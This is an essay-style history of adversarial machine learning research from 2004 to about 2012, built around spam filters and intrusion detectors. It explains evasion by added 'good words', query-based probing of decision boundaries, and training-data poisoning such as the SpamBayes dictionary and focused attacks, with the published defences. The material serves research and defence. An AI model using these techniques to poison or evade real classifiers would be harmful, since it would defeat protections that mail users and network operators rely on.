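# Can machine learning be made secure? The academic debate since 2006 and the case for disclosing flaws

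## What it would mean for a learned system to be secure

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how learned systems behave when someone deliberately tries to make them fail, and of how to defend them. In machine learning, an engineer collects cases with known answers and runs an algorithm that fits a rule to them. This is useful when nobody can write the rule by hand, as in recognising a face or spotting junk mail. Some people want these systems to fail, such as a person on a watch list who wants a camera to miss them, or a spammer who wants junk mail to arrive. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, five computer scientists at Berkeley (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) asked whether learned systems can withstand such people, and researchers have argued about the answer ever since. The question is hard to settle partly because "secure" can mean several things, most of which can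 be shown with a spam filter.

### How a spam filter learns

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a few classes, here spam or legitimate mail. It classifies a message by its features, which are measurable properties. In the simplest filters, each feature records whether a certain word occurs. The learning algorithm estimates how strongly each word indicates spam from the training data, which are past messages with their correct labels.

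A very small spam filter might learn a weight of +3 for "viagra", +1 for "buy", −1.5 each for "meeting" and "agenda", and 0 for everything else. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and labels anything above 2 as spam. "Buy viagra" scores 4, so it is labeled spam. The dividing line at a score of 2 is the decision boundary. Real filters have thousands of features, so the boundary is a surface in a space of thousands of dimensions, and in a neural network that surface is curved and too complex to draw.

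The weights come from minimising a loss, a number that expresses how bad each mistake is. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the common procedure as

f* = argmin over f of [ Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f) ]

Here x is a message, y is its true label, f(x) is the label the filter predicts and ℓ is the loss. The sum runs over the training messages. The term ρ(f) penalises complicated rules, which might otherwise fit the old mail without capturing any general pattern, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

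The formula covers only old messages, so doing well on it is useful only if new messages resemble them. The usual assumption, called stationarity, is that both come from the same probability distribution. Statisticians often also assume that each message is independent of the others. Mail changes with seasons and fashions even without an attacker, and a filter's owner copes by retraining it. A spammer, however, changes the mail on purpose, in whatever way the filter handles worst. Barreno and colleagues see the central problem of secure learning as what to do once someone has deliberately broken stationarity.

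### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

The spammer can easily beat the toy filter. Adding "meeting" and "agenda" to the advertisement lowers its score from 4 to 1, so the message arrives with the sales pitch intact. This is an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes the input but not the trained model. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how real spammers did this. They misspelled the bad words and padded messages with good ones, and in 2005 they began putting the text inside an attached picture, where a text filter could not read it. Filter makers responded by extracting the text from images and keeping signatures of known spam pictures. The spammers then added random noise to their pictures.

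A poisoning attack changes the training data instead. Many filters retrain on incoming mail, which gives outsiders some influence over what the filter learns. In an example from the 2010 article by Barreno and colleagues, a spammer plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words occur cannot tell the two apart. If the harmless message enters the training data as legitimate mail, the advertisement that follows has a better chance. The same trick also works in reverse, with spam full of ordinary business words, after which the filter starts throwing away real letters. (The 2006 paper called evasion "exploratory" and poisoning "causative".)

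Whether a filter withstands such attacks depends on what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Security researchers therefore begin by stating these assumptions in a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence itself. They argue that without one, either no experiment could refute the claim that a defence works, or any experiment could trivially refute it.

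Research and practice now differ most over what the attacker can change. Much of the academic work assumes that the attacker starts from a fixed input and can change it only slightly, up to a limit called the perturbation budget (ε). Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that a spammer has no starting message to stay close to and can use any text or picture that delivers the advertisement. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need changes no human could detect, and found no compelling case. Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-change assumption matches real threats poorly but defend it as a minimum, since a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. That seems right, but passing such a test shows rather little about whether a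 model can stop spam, because real spammers are limited mostly by the fact that heavily disguised advertisements sell less.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's internals, which for the spam filter means the word list and every weight. With black-box access, the attacker can only send messages and see whether the filter marks them as spam, for instance by opening an account with the same mail provider. Many cases fall in between. For example, a spammer who knows roughly what kind of filter is in use can collect similar mail, train a substitute filter, find messages that get past it, and try those on the real one. Biggio and Roli add that even a supposedly ignorant attacker knows quite a lot, such as what the system is for and therefore what kind of data went into it.

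Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe black-box attacks as the most practical in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the reference taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST. Researchers nonetheless prefer to test defences under white-box access, for a reason that comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". In the modern version, given by Petitcolas (2023) in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, security must lie only in the choice of keys, and everything else is assumed to be public. This is because designs leak and are slow to replace, whereas a key is easy to change.

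A learned model has no obvious equivalent of a cryptographic key. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep some information secret, provided that the defender can easily replace it if it leaks and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. The weights of a spam filter meet neither condition well. Retraining on similar mail produces a similar filter, and a patient spammer can estimate the weight of a word by sending messages with and without it. Hiding the training data may still slow an attacker down. Barreno and colleagues recommended it in 2010 for that reason, but noted that complete secrecy is difficult in most situations.

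### Why 99.9% accuracy is not security

Suppose the filter catches 999 of every 1,000 spam messages. For an ordinary user this is excellent. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, worked out what such a figure is worth against someone who keeps trying. If a classifier errs at a rate r, an attacker who submits ordinary examples at random needs on average 1/r tries to find a mistake, which here means 1,000 messages. From then on the attacker just sends the successful message again. Over a run of m messages the error rate becomes

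(m − 1/r) / m

If the spammer sends 10,000 messages, the filter fails on 90% of them. If the spammer sends a million, the filter fails on 99.9%, which used to be its success rate. The spammer doesn't need to know how the filter works.

Goodfellow gives the example of an image classifier with a 2% error rate. An attacker needs about 50 tries to find an error, and the total error rate over 10,000 images is 99.51%. To limit that total to 5% over the same number of images, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of roughly one in 10,000. Goodfellow thinks this is impossible for many tasks because some of their inputs are ambiguous for any classifier.

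Overall accuracy can also overstate how well a filter stops spam. If one message in ten is spam, a filter that classifies 99.9% of all mail correctly might still miss 1% of the spam. A spammer would then need about 100 tries to get a message through, rather than the 1,000 that the overall figure suggests.

More testing on ordinary mail does not fix this. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system looks the same as one that never fails. But an attacker has no reason to search at random, and the spammer who added "meeting" and "agenda" targeted a weakness directly.

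A mail provider would notice ten thousand copies of one message and block it. This is close to what Goodfellow recommends, a system that keeps changing after its owners deploy it. The history of picture spam suggests that the spammer would then vary the copies, but each variation takes some work. Randomizing the verdicts of a fixed filter helps less. If the filter labels even one spam message legitimate more than half the time, a spammer who finds that message can keep sending it and get through at that rate, however accurate the filter is on average.

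The measures researchers use for attacked models have a milder form of the same weakness. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the perturbation budget. It accounts for the worst alteration of each input but still averages over the inputs, whereas a spammer chooses which input to start from.

### Three questions in one word

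In the strictest sense, a machine learning model is secure if it has no exploitable errors. Carlini and colleagues call this a negative goal, because the defender has to show that no attack works, since the attacker needs only one that does. Cryptographers can often prove such things under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues report that no comparable proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms, so the evidence for most defences is that they have worked so far. A spam filter seems unlikely to meet this standard even in principle, because people disagree about which messages are spam.

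Security may also be a matter of money. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) is a report from the Microsoft staff who attack the company's own AI products to find their faults. It says that no system is completely foolproof, and that the practical aim is to push the cost of a successful attack well above what the attacker would gain. Saltzer and Schroeder had already suggested in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that designers compare the cost of getting round a protection with the resources of a likely attacker.

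On this reading, ordinary accuracy matters again. If each trial message costs the spammer c and the error rate is r, finding a mistake costs about c/r. At one cent a message and an error rate of one in 1,000, that is $10. Cutting the error rate tenfold raises it to $100, which might deter someone selling fake watches but would not deter a gang after a company's bank details. The defender can also raise c. Goodfellow's example is a guarded door with face recognition, where every failed attempt risks arrest, so even a fallible system may deter intruders. Most of that deterrence disappears if they can buy the same system and practise at home.

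The two readings lead to different verdicts on the same defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. This is correct if the question is whether exploitable errors exist, but a mail provider facing millions of attempts a day could reasonably care about the extra nine seconds. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) partly reconciles the two readings by including computational effort in the threat model, so that researchers can state how much effort a claim of robustness covers.

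A system may be safe even if the model inside it is not. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a self-driving car must cope with a missing stop sign anyway, because signs blow over in the wind, and a car that can do that has some protection against a sign that someone has tampered with. The Microsoft team goes further about language models, the programs behind chatbots. It says a designer must assume that a model that reads untrusted text may produce any output, and must build the rest of the system accordingly. For email, this would mean that the mail program never runs an attachment by itself and the company never pays an invoice without a phone call to confirm it. These measures help a lot against fraud and malicious software, but not against plain advertising, where the filter is the only defence because the harm is complete once the message reaches the inbox.

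### Vulnerabilities, patches and disclosure

In ordinary software, a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use to break a system's security. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) calls a vulnerability exploitable when it is an accepted issue with a credible attack path under an explicit threat model. A patch is a change to the software that removes the weakness. In one of Microsoft's cases, a video-processing AI service was running an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, and a malicious file could make the service send requests into its own internal network. The service's engineers installed a secure version and isolated the component. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a public catalogue number for one particular vulnerability, such as CVE-2014-0160 for the "Heartbleed" bug of 2014. It lets people confirm they are discussing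 the same fault. In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a vulnerability reports it privately to those who can fix it, and publishes after they have had time to act, often about 90 days. This custom developed around faults that somebody could patch, like the one in FFmpeg. The toy filter's weakness to the word "meeting" is harder to classify in these terms because its code contains no mistake.

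## 2004 to 2006: spam filters and the first statement of the question

Before Barreno and colleagues asked whether machine learning can be secure, other researchers had studied both ways of beating the toy spam filter: corrupting its training data and disguising the message. Theorists studied corrupted training data first, about twenty years earlier.

### How much false data a learner can tolerate

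In 1985 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant described a learner that gets some share of its examples from an adversary, who can make them anything at all. Theorists still refer to this model, for instance in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025). Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), worked out how large the adversary's share can be before learning fails. Their adversary has unlimited computing power and knows both the true rule and the learner's internal state. Suppose the learner must get fewer than a fraction ε of new cases wrong. (This ε is an error rate and has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.) Then, for nearly every kind of rule, the adversary's share β has to satisfy

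β < ε / (1 + ε)

An error target of 5% therefore requires a share under about 4.8%.

The proof constructs a situation in which the learner cannot tell two rules apart. Suppose that either newsletters are spam and invoices are legitimate, or the other way round, and that each makes up 5% of its class. If newsletters are in fact the spam, the 105 training messages labeled spam include 95 ordinary advertisements, 5 newsletters and 5 invoices that the attacker has falsely labeled. The 105 messages labeled legitimate include 95 ordinary letters, 5 invoices and 5 newsletters that the attacker has falsely labeled.

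The learner now gets newsletters and invoices equally often under each label. If invoices had been the spam, an attacker could have produced the same 210 messages, so the learner can only guess. A wrong guess gives a 5% error rate, which misses the target. The attacker needed 5 messages in 105, or 4.8%. A better algorithm doesn't help, and neither does more mail, because it arrives in the same proportions.

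This is a worst case. Kearns and Li also showed that, for many kinds of rule, a learner can reach its target if the adversary's share stays below ε/4 (1.25% in the example), although finding a suitable rule may take impractically long. Errors that aren't malicious do much less harm, and some learners can cope with any error rate below one half when labels are wrong purely by chance.

### Whether spammers could find the right words

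People who built spam filters were more optimistic. Paul Graham, who had helped to popularise Bayesian filters, wrote in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that filters were winning and that his own still caught over 99.7% of spam. Bayesian filters weigh each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. Graham thought they would be hard to fool because the most useful innocent words, such as friends' names and the jargon of a job, differ for each recipient, and he saw no way for a spammer to learn them.

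John Graham-Cumming of POPFile, a Bayesian filter, tested whether added words could get spam past a filter at a spam conference at MIT in 2004. He first added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. Then he gave the imaginary spammer feedback by putting a web bug in each message, a remote image that shows the sender that the message has arrived. He trained a second Bayesian filter on the words in the messages that got through, so that it learned to beat the first. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get spam past the filter. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) called this attack impractical and pointed out that a mail program can stop it by not loading remote images.

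A critic on a programmers' mailing list objected that the 10,000 messages were unnecessary, since the spammer could take words from the victim's web pages and old posts. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, replied that he had tried that too. It worked less well than the feedback attack, but around 40% of the uncommon words he found near his email address were strong signs of legitimate mail. Spammers could therefore find some of the secret vocabulary Graham described if the victim wrote a lot online.

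In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek measured the problem on a much larger scale, training two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so much real spam already contained them. Words that were common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked far better. A spammer with no access to the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer, and 30 were enough for a spammer who could send test messages.

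A maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than a naive Bayes filter, the simplest Bayesian kind, but it was not clearly safer. It relied more heavily on a few words. Adding the single word it most strongly associated with legitimate mail gave the typical blocked message 63% of what it needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Spammers still had to find such words, and those who could only guess had a slightly easier time with naive Bayes.

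In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) showed how a spammer can use test messages to find a good disguise. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, and changes the first into the second one word at a time until the filter delivers it. The last two messages differ by a single word and lie on either side of the decision boundary. In the toy filter, "buy viagra" scores 4 and "buy viagra meeting" scores 2.5, so the filter blocks both. Adding "agenda" lowers the score to 1, and the filter delivers the message. The spammer learns from this change that "agenda" has a negative weight.

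If features vary continuously, an attacker can estimate all the weights of such a filter to any desired precision, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially. Estimating the weights is harder when each feature records only whether a word is present. Lowd and Meek proved that finding out whether a given word ever affects the verdict is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always works. But a spammer doesn't need to know every weight. Lowd and Meek's algorithm starts from a message that the filter delivers and treats each difference from the text the spammer wants to send as a change. It undoes a change whenever the filter still delivers the result, and otherwise tries to replace two changes with one. When neither works any longer, the message contains at most twice as many changes as the minimum needed to get past the filter.

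The attack did better than that on the Hotmail filters. In more than half of the successful runs, the cost of the disguise was within 17% of the minimum, and it was never more than 50% above it. With a list of 1,000 common words, the typical attack took about 25,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 10,000 against maximum entropy. At one cent a message, that is $250 and $100, which is affordable if the disguise keeps working. However, the filters in these experiments did not change while the attacker studied them. Frequent retraining made the attacks less effective in Lowd and Meek's preliminary tests, and they left open whether knowledge of the current filter would help against later versions.

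They also defended publishing this sort of research. They saw learning the weaknesses of current classifiers as the only way to fix them, though they wrote that solving a spammer's problems might seem counterproductive. Graham-Cumming similarly wanted researchers to find the attacks and countermeasures before spammers did.

### A filter that expects the spammer

All of these attacks worked on filters that did not account for spammers altering messages to evade them. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues designed one that did. They described spam filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter's owner. In one version, the spammer gains 20 units when a message gets through and loses 1 for each added word, so adding more than 20 words is never worthwhile. The filter's owner gains 1 unit for each correct verdict, loses 1 for each spam message delivered,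 and loses 10 or more for each legitimate message blocked.

The spammer's best move against an ordinary filter is to add whichever words bring the message under the spam threshold with the least effort. The filter's owner can predict this move. When an innocent-looking message arrives, the new filter calculates which spam messages the spammer would have turned into exactly this one, and adds their probability to the chance that it is spam. A message with just enough words like "meeting" and "agenda" to pass the ordinary filter therefore becomes suspicious.

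Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages. Once the spammer could add words, the ordinary filter missed all 481. The new filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages. It helped less when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, cutting the number missed from 408 to 164.

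These numbers are impressive, but the assumptions favored the filter's owner. Each side knew the other's costs, the training data were clean, and the spammer didn't know that the filter had changed. Lowd and Meek considered it unrealistic to assume that the spammer knew the filter perfectly. It seems just as unrealistic to assume that the owner knew how the spammer would disguise messages, which the new filter relies on to reverse the disguise.

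Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for more rounds, and it never settled. Spammers used the most innocent words until the filter adjusted to them, then switched to other words while the abandoned ones gradually came to look innocent again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, both well above that of an ordinary filter, so anticipating the spammer was still worthwhile.

### The three axes of an attack

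The 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues brought these separate problems into one framework. Its main example is an intrusion detection system, a program that monitors network traffic and labels each event as normal or an intrusion. Experts used to write the rules for such systems by hand, but those rules often missed new kinds of intrusion. A system that learns what normal traffic looks like might catch them, as long as nobody misleads it during training.

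Barreno and colleagues classify attacks on the learner along three axes, starting with the attacker's influence. A causative attacker, or poisoner, might send an intrusion detector chosen traffic until it learns to accept a known exploit. An exploratory attacker probes the trained detector to find an intrusion it already accepts. This category is slightly wider than evasion because it also includes probing just to learn how the detector works.

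Attacks also vary in specificity. A targeted attacker wants to get one particular exploit past the detector, perhaps because it is the only one that works on the victim's server. An indiscriminate attacker will accept any exploit that gets through. The paper treats specificity as a continuous scale, with many attackers somewhere in the middle.

The last axis is the kind of harm. An integrity attack makes the detector label an intrusion as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors that the detector becomes useless, for example by making it reject legitimate web connections until an administrator switches it off. Graham-Cumming relates that Stern, Mason and Shepherd had already tried something similar on a spam filter in 2004, by putting common English words into the spam it trained on. In one test, the share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67%.

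The axes combine, so an attacker who trains the detector to block a single company's customers carries out a targeted causative availability attack. Lowd and Meek's spammer makes an exploratory attack on integrity, while Kearns and Li's adversary makes a causative attack. NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, keeps much of this scheme. It still separates integrity from availability and poisoning from evasion, and it adds privacy breaches, misuse and supply-chain attacks.

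### Five defences and their costs

Barreno and colleagues propose five kinds of defence. They call this part of the paper "speculative" and leave the question of how well the defences work to future research.

Regularization, the penalty on complicated rules in the formula for training a filter, smooths out odd corners of the decision boundary that an attacker might exploit. It can also build in prior knowledge, such as a reasonable guess about normal traffic, so that the learner depends less on data an attacker may have tampered with. But honest data also have less influence, so a heavily regularized detector will be slow to adapt if the network really changes.

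The owner can also try to detect attacks. After each round of training, the owner runs the detector on a test set of known intrusions and close variants. If it suddenly misses many of them, someone may have poisoned the training data. To catch probing, the owner can look for a sudden cluster of events near the decision boundary. Barreno and colleagues compare this with detecting port scans, in which intruders try one network connection after another to see which are open. Port-scan detection had already become an arms race, so detecting probes would probably also require continual maintenance. Even after detecting an attack, the owner is left with data that might be tainted, and the more of it the attacker controls, the more the owner has to discard.

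Disinformation means misleading the attacker about the state of the detector. For instance, the owner might set a trap by making it appear that the detector doesn't recognise a certain intrusion. A sudden rise in that intrusion's use then reveals that an attacker is present. Barreno and colleagues do not estimate the harm this might do. False signals meant for attackers could also confuse honest users, who may have no other way of finding out why the system blocked them.

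Randomization shifts the decision boundary slightly. This mainly hinders targeted attacks, because an attacker who needs one particular point to fall on the right side can no longer be sure how far to push the boundary. It also raises the error rate on ordinary traffic, and the authors did not know how much randomness would be best.

The last defence, information hiding, involves a choice about where to train. A detector trained separately on each company's network is harder to study from outside, but it sees little data and learns nothing from intrusions elsewhere. A detector trained on everyone's data adapts faster, but an attacker can get a copy and practise on it. Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the learning algorithm either way, and might then learn a good deal about the detector's state from a few well-chosen probes. They were unsure how much keeping the training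 data secret would help.

### Dragging a detector off centre

The paper does include one exact result, about poisoning a very simple detector. The detector calculates the average of its training data and draws a ball of fixed radius (a hypersphere, when there are many features) around it. It accepts points inside the ball as normal and treats those outside as anomalies. Now and then it retrains on every point it has accepted, which moves the ball to the new average.

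An attacker wants the detector to accept an intrusion that lies outside the ball. The attacker sends points at the edge of the ball, in the direction of the intrusion. The detector accepts them, and when it retrains, the ball moves toward the intrusion. The attacker repeats this at each new edge until the centre is within one radius of the intrusion, and the detector then accepts the intrusion as normal.

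Barreno and colleagues first assume the worst, which is that the attacker knows everything about the detector and supplies all of its data. Let M₁, M₂ and so on be the total number of points after each round. In round i, the new points make up a share 1 − Mᵢ₋₁/Mᵢ of the total. Each of them lies one radius from the old centre, so the centre moves by that share of a radius. The first round moves it a full radius, since there are no earlier points to hold it back. After T rounds the total movement, in radii, is

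D = T − (M₁/M₂ + M₂/M₃ + … + Mₜ₋₁/Mₜ), where t = T

Suppose the attacker wants to move the centre by three radii in five rounds. The best plan is to send 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, so that the total doubles each time after the first. The first round moves the centre by one radius and each of the other four moves it by half a radius, which makes three. The attacker has used 16 points. In general, the number of points M needed is at least

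M ≥ ((T − 1)/(T − D))^(T−1)

This gives a bound of 16 points for D = 3 and T = 5. An attacker with more rounds needs fewer points, because points sent early make the centre harder to move later, and extra rounds allow the attacker to send fewer at a time. With ten rounds the bound falls to about 9.6, and with unlimited time it approaches e^(D−1), or about 7.4. Points can't be divided, so the actual minimum with unlimited time is 11, sent one per round. Sending every point in the first round would move the centre by only one radius, however many points the attacker used.

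So far the detector looks hopeless, but it has had no honest data at all. Barreno and colleagues next suppose that it starts with N clean points. If the attacker sends one point per round, the first moves the centre by 1/(N + 1) of a radius, the second by 1/(N + 2), and so on. The sum of these steps after M points is at most ln(1 + M/N), and solving for M gives

M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

With 1,000 clean points, the attacker needs about 1,718 points to move the centre by one radius and about 19,086 to move it by three.

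This partly favours the defender. Doubling the clean data doubles the number of points the attacker needs, and that number grows exponentially with the distance. A smaller ball helps even more because distance is measured in radii. If the owner halves the radius, moving the centre by one old radius means moving it by two new ones, which takes about 6,389 points instead of 1,718. A smaller ball will presumably also reject more honest traffic. The attack also takes time, because no round can move the centre by more than one radius. A detector that retrains once a day therefore cannot move three radii in less than three days. Finishing in ten rounds would take about 34,400 points by the same arithmetic, rather than 19,086.

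How difficult that is depends on the setting. A busy network can carry 19,000 packets in a second, so the number of points alone may not deter an attacker, although waiting for thousands of retraining rounds might. Intrusions just outside the ball also still require few points. Moving the centre by a twentieth of a radius takes only about 51, or roughly 5% of the data, which is compatible with Kearns and Li's warning about small shares of false examples. However, the model adds no honest traffic after the start. In a real network, such traffic would tend to pull the centre back, and Barreno and colleagues suggest including it as an extension.

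Graham-Cumming had published an experiment a month earlier with a spam filter that likewise retrained on its own verdicts. He sent it spam messages that each contained a single random eight-letter word. The filter learned each word as a spam word, which diluted the evidence from real spam words. After 341,700 of these messages, its success rate on real spam fell from 99.80% to about 97%, and 101 of 3,417 spam messages got through. He concluded that poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable". That was a fair reading of his results, but it depended on the attack he had chosen. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, later showed that an attacker could make another filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages.

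### What the 2006 paper left open

Barreno and colleagues end by repeating the question in their title, without concluding that machine learning cannot be secure. They offer their framework as a way of understanding the question, then list five areas for further research.

One open question is how much secrecy helps. Does every exploratory attack become trivial if the attacker knows everything about the system, and which attacks still work if the attacker knows nothing? Another is whether a system that keeps learning can avoid an arms race like the one over spam, perhaps with a retraining strategy based on game theory. The game that Dalvi and colleagues studied never ended, which was discouraging, but it covered only one filter and a spammer with a fairly simple strategy.

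"Can Machine Learning Be Secure?" also called for a way to measure the effects of attacks, so that a system's owner could compare learning algorithms and calculate risks. It warned that the obvious method, attacking each algorithm in a standard way and recording how it performs, would only start another arms race, because attackers would turn to attacks the test left out.

They also asked when an attack on a learner can be detected, for instance through a slow drift in the data. The ball's steady movement in one direction is one sign an owner might look for, though gradual poisoning may be hard to distinguish from a legitimate change in traffic.

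Barreno and colleagues' most ambitious hope was for security proofs. Limiting how much each answer from a detector reveals would also limit how well an attacker could map its decision boundary. They even imagined, though they gave no example, boundaries that would provably give an attacker no information about points the detector had not yet classified. An attacker might then know the detector completely and still be unable to find, in any reasonable time, one of the few intrusions it would accept.

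## 2007 to 2013: poisoned training data and attacks on nonlinear classifiers

Barreno and colleagues had shown in theory that an attacker could shift a simple detector off centre. Two years later, Nelson and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tried poisoning a real product, the free spam filter SpamBayes, which had over 700,000 downloads. They wanted to know how much damage an attacker could do by controlling only a small part of the training mail.

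### Turning ordinary words into spam words

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam). Let N_S and N_H be the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) the numbers of those that contain the word w. The raw score is

P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

SpamBayes gives a word that occurs in 3% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail a score of 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. It pulls the scores of rare words toward a default value, because a handful of messages is weak evidence. It then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words into a score for the whole message. By default, it labels messages scoring up to 0.15 as legitimate, those above 0.9 as spam, and the rest as "unsure".

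Nelson and colleagues considered an organisation that regularly retrains its spam filter on all its incoming mail. They assumed that the attacker can write anything in the body of a message but has little control over its headers, and that every attack message enters the training data labelled as spam. Careful labelling doesn't protect against this attack, because the messages really are spam.

Suppose "agenda" occurs in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and in none of 5,000 spam messages, so its raw score is 0. The attacker sends 101 messages that contain it. The word now occurs in about 2% of the spam, and its score rises to 0.66. The score of a word that occurs in 1,000 of the legitimate messages would rise only to 0.09. Rare words are the easiest to corrupt, but any one of them is unlikely to appear in the next legitimate message. The attacker does best to include as many words as possible,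 because the words' scores do not affect one another and raising one never lowers a message's score.

This is the dictionary attack. Nelson and colleagues tried it with an English dictionary of 98,568 words and with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. They also simulated an ideal attack containing every possible word. In their 2010 article, Barreno and colleagues report what happened to legitimate mail when attack messages made up 1% of training inboxes of about 1,000 messages:

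| Training data | Labeled legitimate | Unsure | Labeled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The Usenet list worked better than the dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. In the 2008 experiments, which used 10,000 messages, it made the filter misfile 36% of legitimate mail when the attacker controlled the same 1% of training messages. Few people would keep a filter like that, and once they switch it off they see all the spam.

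The 1% is a share of messages, but the attack messages were very long. At 2% of the mail, the Usenet attack's 204 messages contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original messages together, or about 86% of all the text. SpamBayes counts how many messages contain each word, so a longer message corrupts more words without giving any of them extra weight. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason (2008) suggested limiting how many words the filter learns from each message. Mason also knew of a very similar attack from 2004 and had not seen spammers use it in the four years since. Perhaps it wasn't profitable, because a spammer who ruins a filter also helps every other spammer.

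The focused attack needs less text, and its motive is clearer. A dishonest contractor, for example, might send spam containing the names of competing companies, their products and their staff to stop a customer from receiving rival bids. In the 2010 results, an attacker who again controlled 1% of the training mail and guessed half the words in the target message kept the filter from labeling it legitimate 94% of the time. Guessing a tenth of the words worked 22% of the time.

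### Testing each message before learning from it

The Berkeley group's main defence was Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). It trains small copies of the filter with and without a new message, then compares them on a quiz set of messages with known labels. If adding the message causes an unusually large number of extra mistakes, RONI leaves it out of the training data. RONI caught every dictionary message and brought the share of legitimate mail labeled correctly back to 95%.

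RONI also rejected about 3% of harmless training mail. With no attack under way, this lowered the filter's accuracy on legitimate mail from 97% to 95%, but raised the share of spam it caught from 80% to 87%, apparently because training on some ordinary messages had made it worse at recognising spam. Training took about a hundred times as long with the unoptimised version tested. Barreno and colleagues also worried that RONI might reject new kinds of spam, which a filter needs to learn about.

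RONI was much less effective against focused attacks. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target message, RONI removed only a quarter of the attack messages, and 79% of the targets were still misclassified. A focused attack is aimed at one future message, and the quiz set may contain nothing like it.

Nelson and colleagues also tried moving the thresholds while leaving the corrupted scores alone. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so higher thresholds might still separate them. With the new thresholds, the filter never labeled legitimate mail as spam, but it labeled almost all spam as unsure, even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the inbox.

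### What an attacker can reach

The SpamBayes attacker could write a few whole messages but could not alter anyone else's mail. Other attackers face different limits. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) write in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that an attacker's influence depends largely on the application and can range from complete control over some training examples to a slight bias in how the data are generated.

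Their example of the second kind is an internet provider that watches for denial-of-service attacks, floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a target. The provider's detector learns how traffic on the network normally varies. An attacker can add to the provider's measurements, though not replace them, by sending extra traffic along the route of a planned flood. The detector learns that volume on this route varies a lot, and later treats the flood as normal variation. When the attacker increased the extra traffic by 5% or 15% a week, the detector missed many more floods within a few weeks. An increase of 1% a week took much longer to work but was harder to notice. The attack resembles the slow shift of the ball in the 2006 paper, but it targets a detector that other researchers had proposed for real networks.

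Huang and colleagues also modeled the contest between defender and attacker as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, and the attacker, who may know that choice, decides how to corrupt the training data, the test data or both. They expanded the harms in the 2006 taxonomy to include breaches of privacy, in which an attacker uses a system's answers to infer confidential information from its training data.

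"Adversarial Machine Learning" gave the field its current name. The paper called it "an emerging field of study" and was based on a talk that co-author J. D. Tygar gave at a 2010 workshop on AI and security. Biggio and Roli cite that workshop series, a 2007 meeting and a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* as evidence against the common belief that the field began in 2014 with attacks on deep networks.

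### One bad point in a hundred and one

The dictionary attack follows a simple rule of including every word, but no such rule is available for most classifiers. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, instead calculated the most damaging training point. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible between them, while allowing a few training points on the wrong side with a penalty. Only the points on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary determine where the boundary lies.

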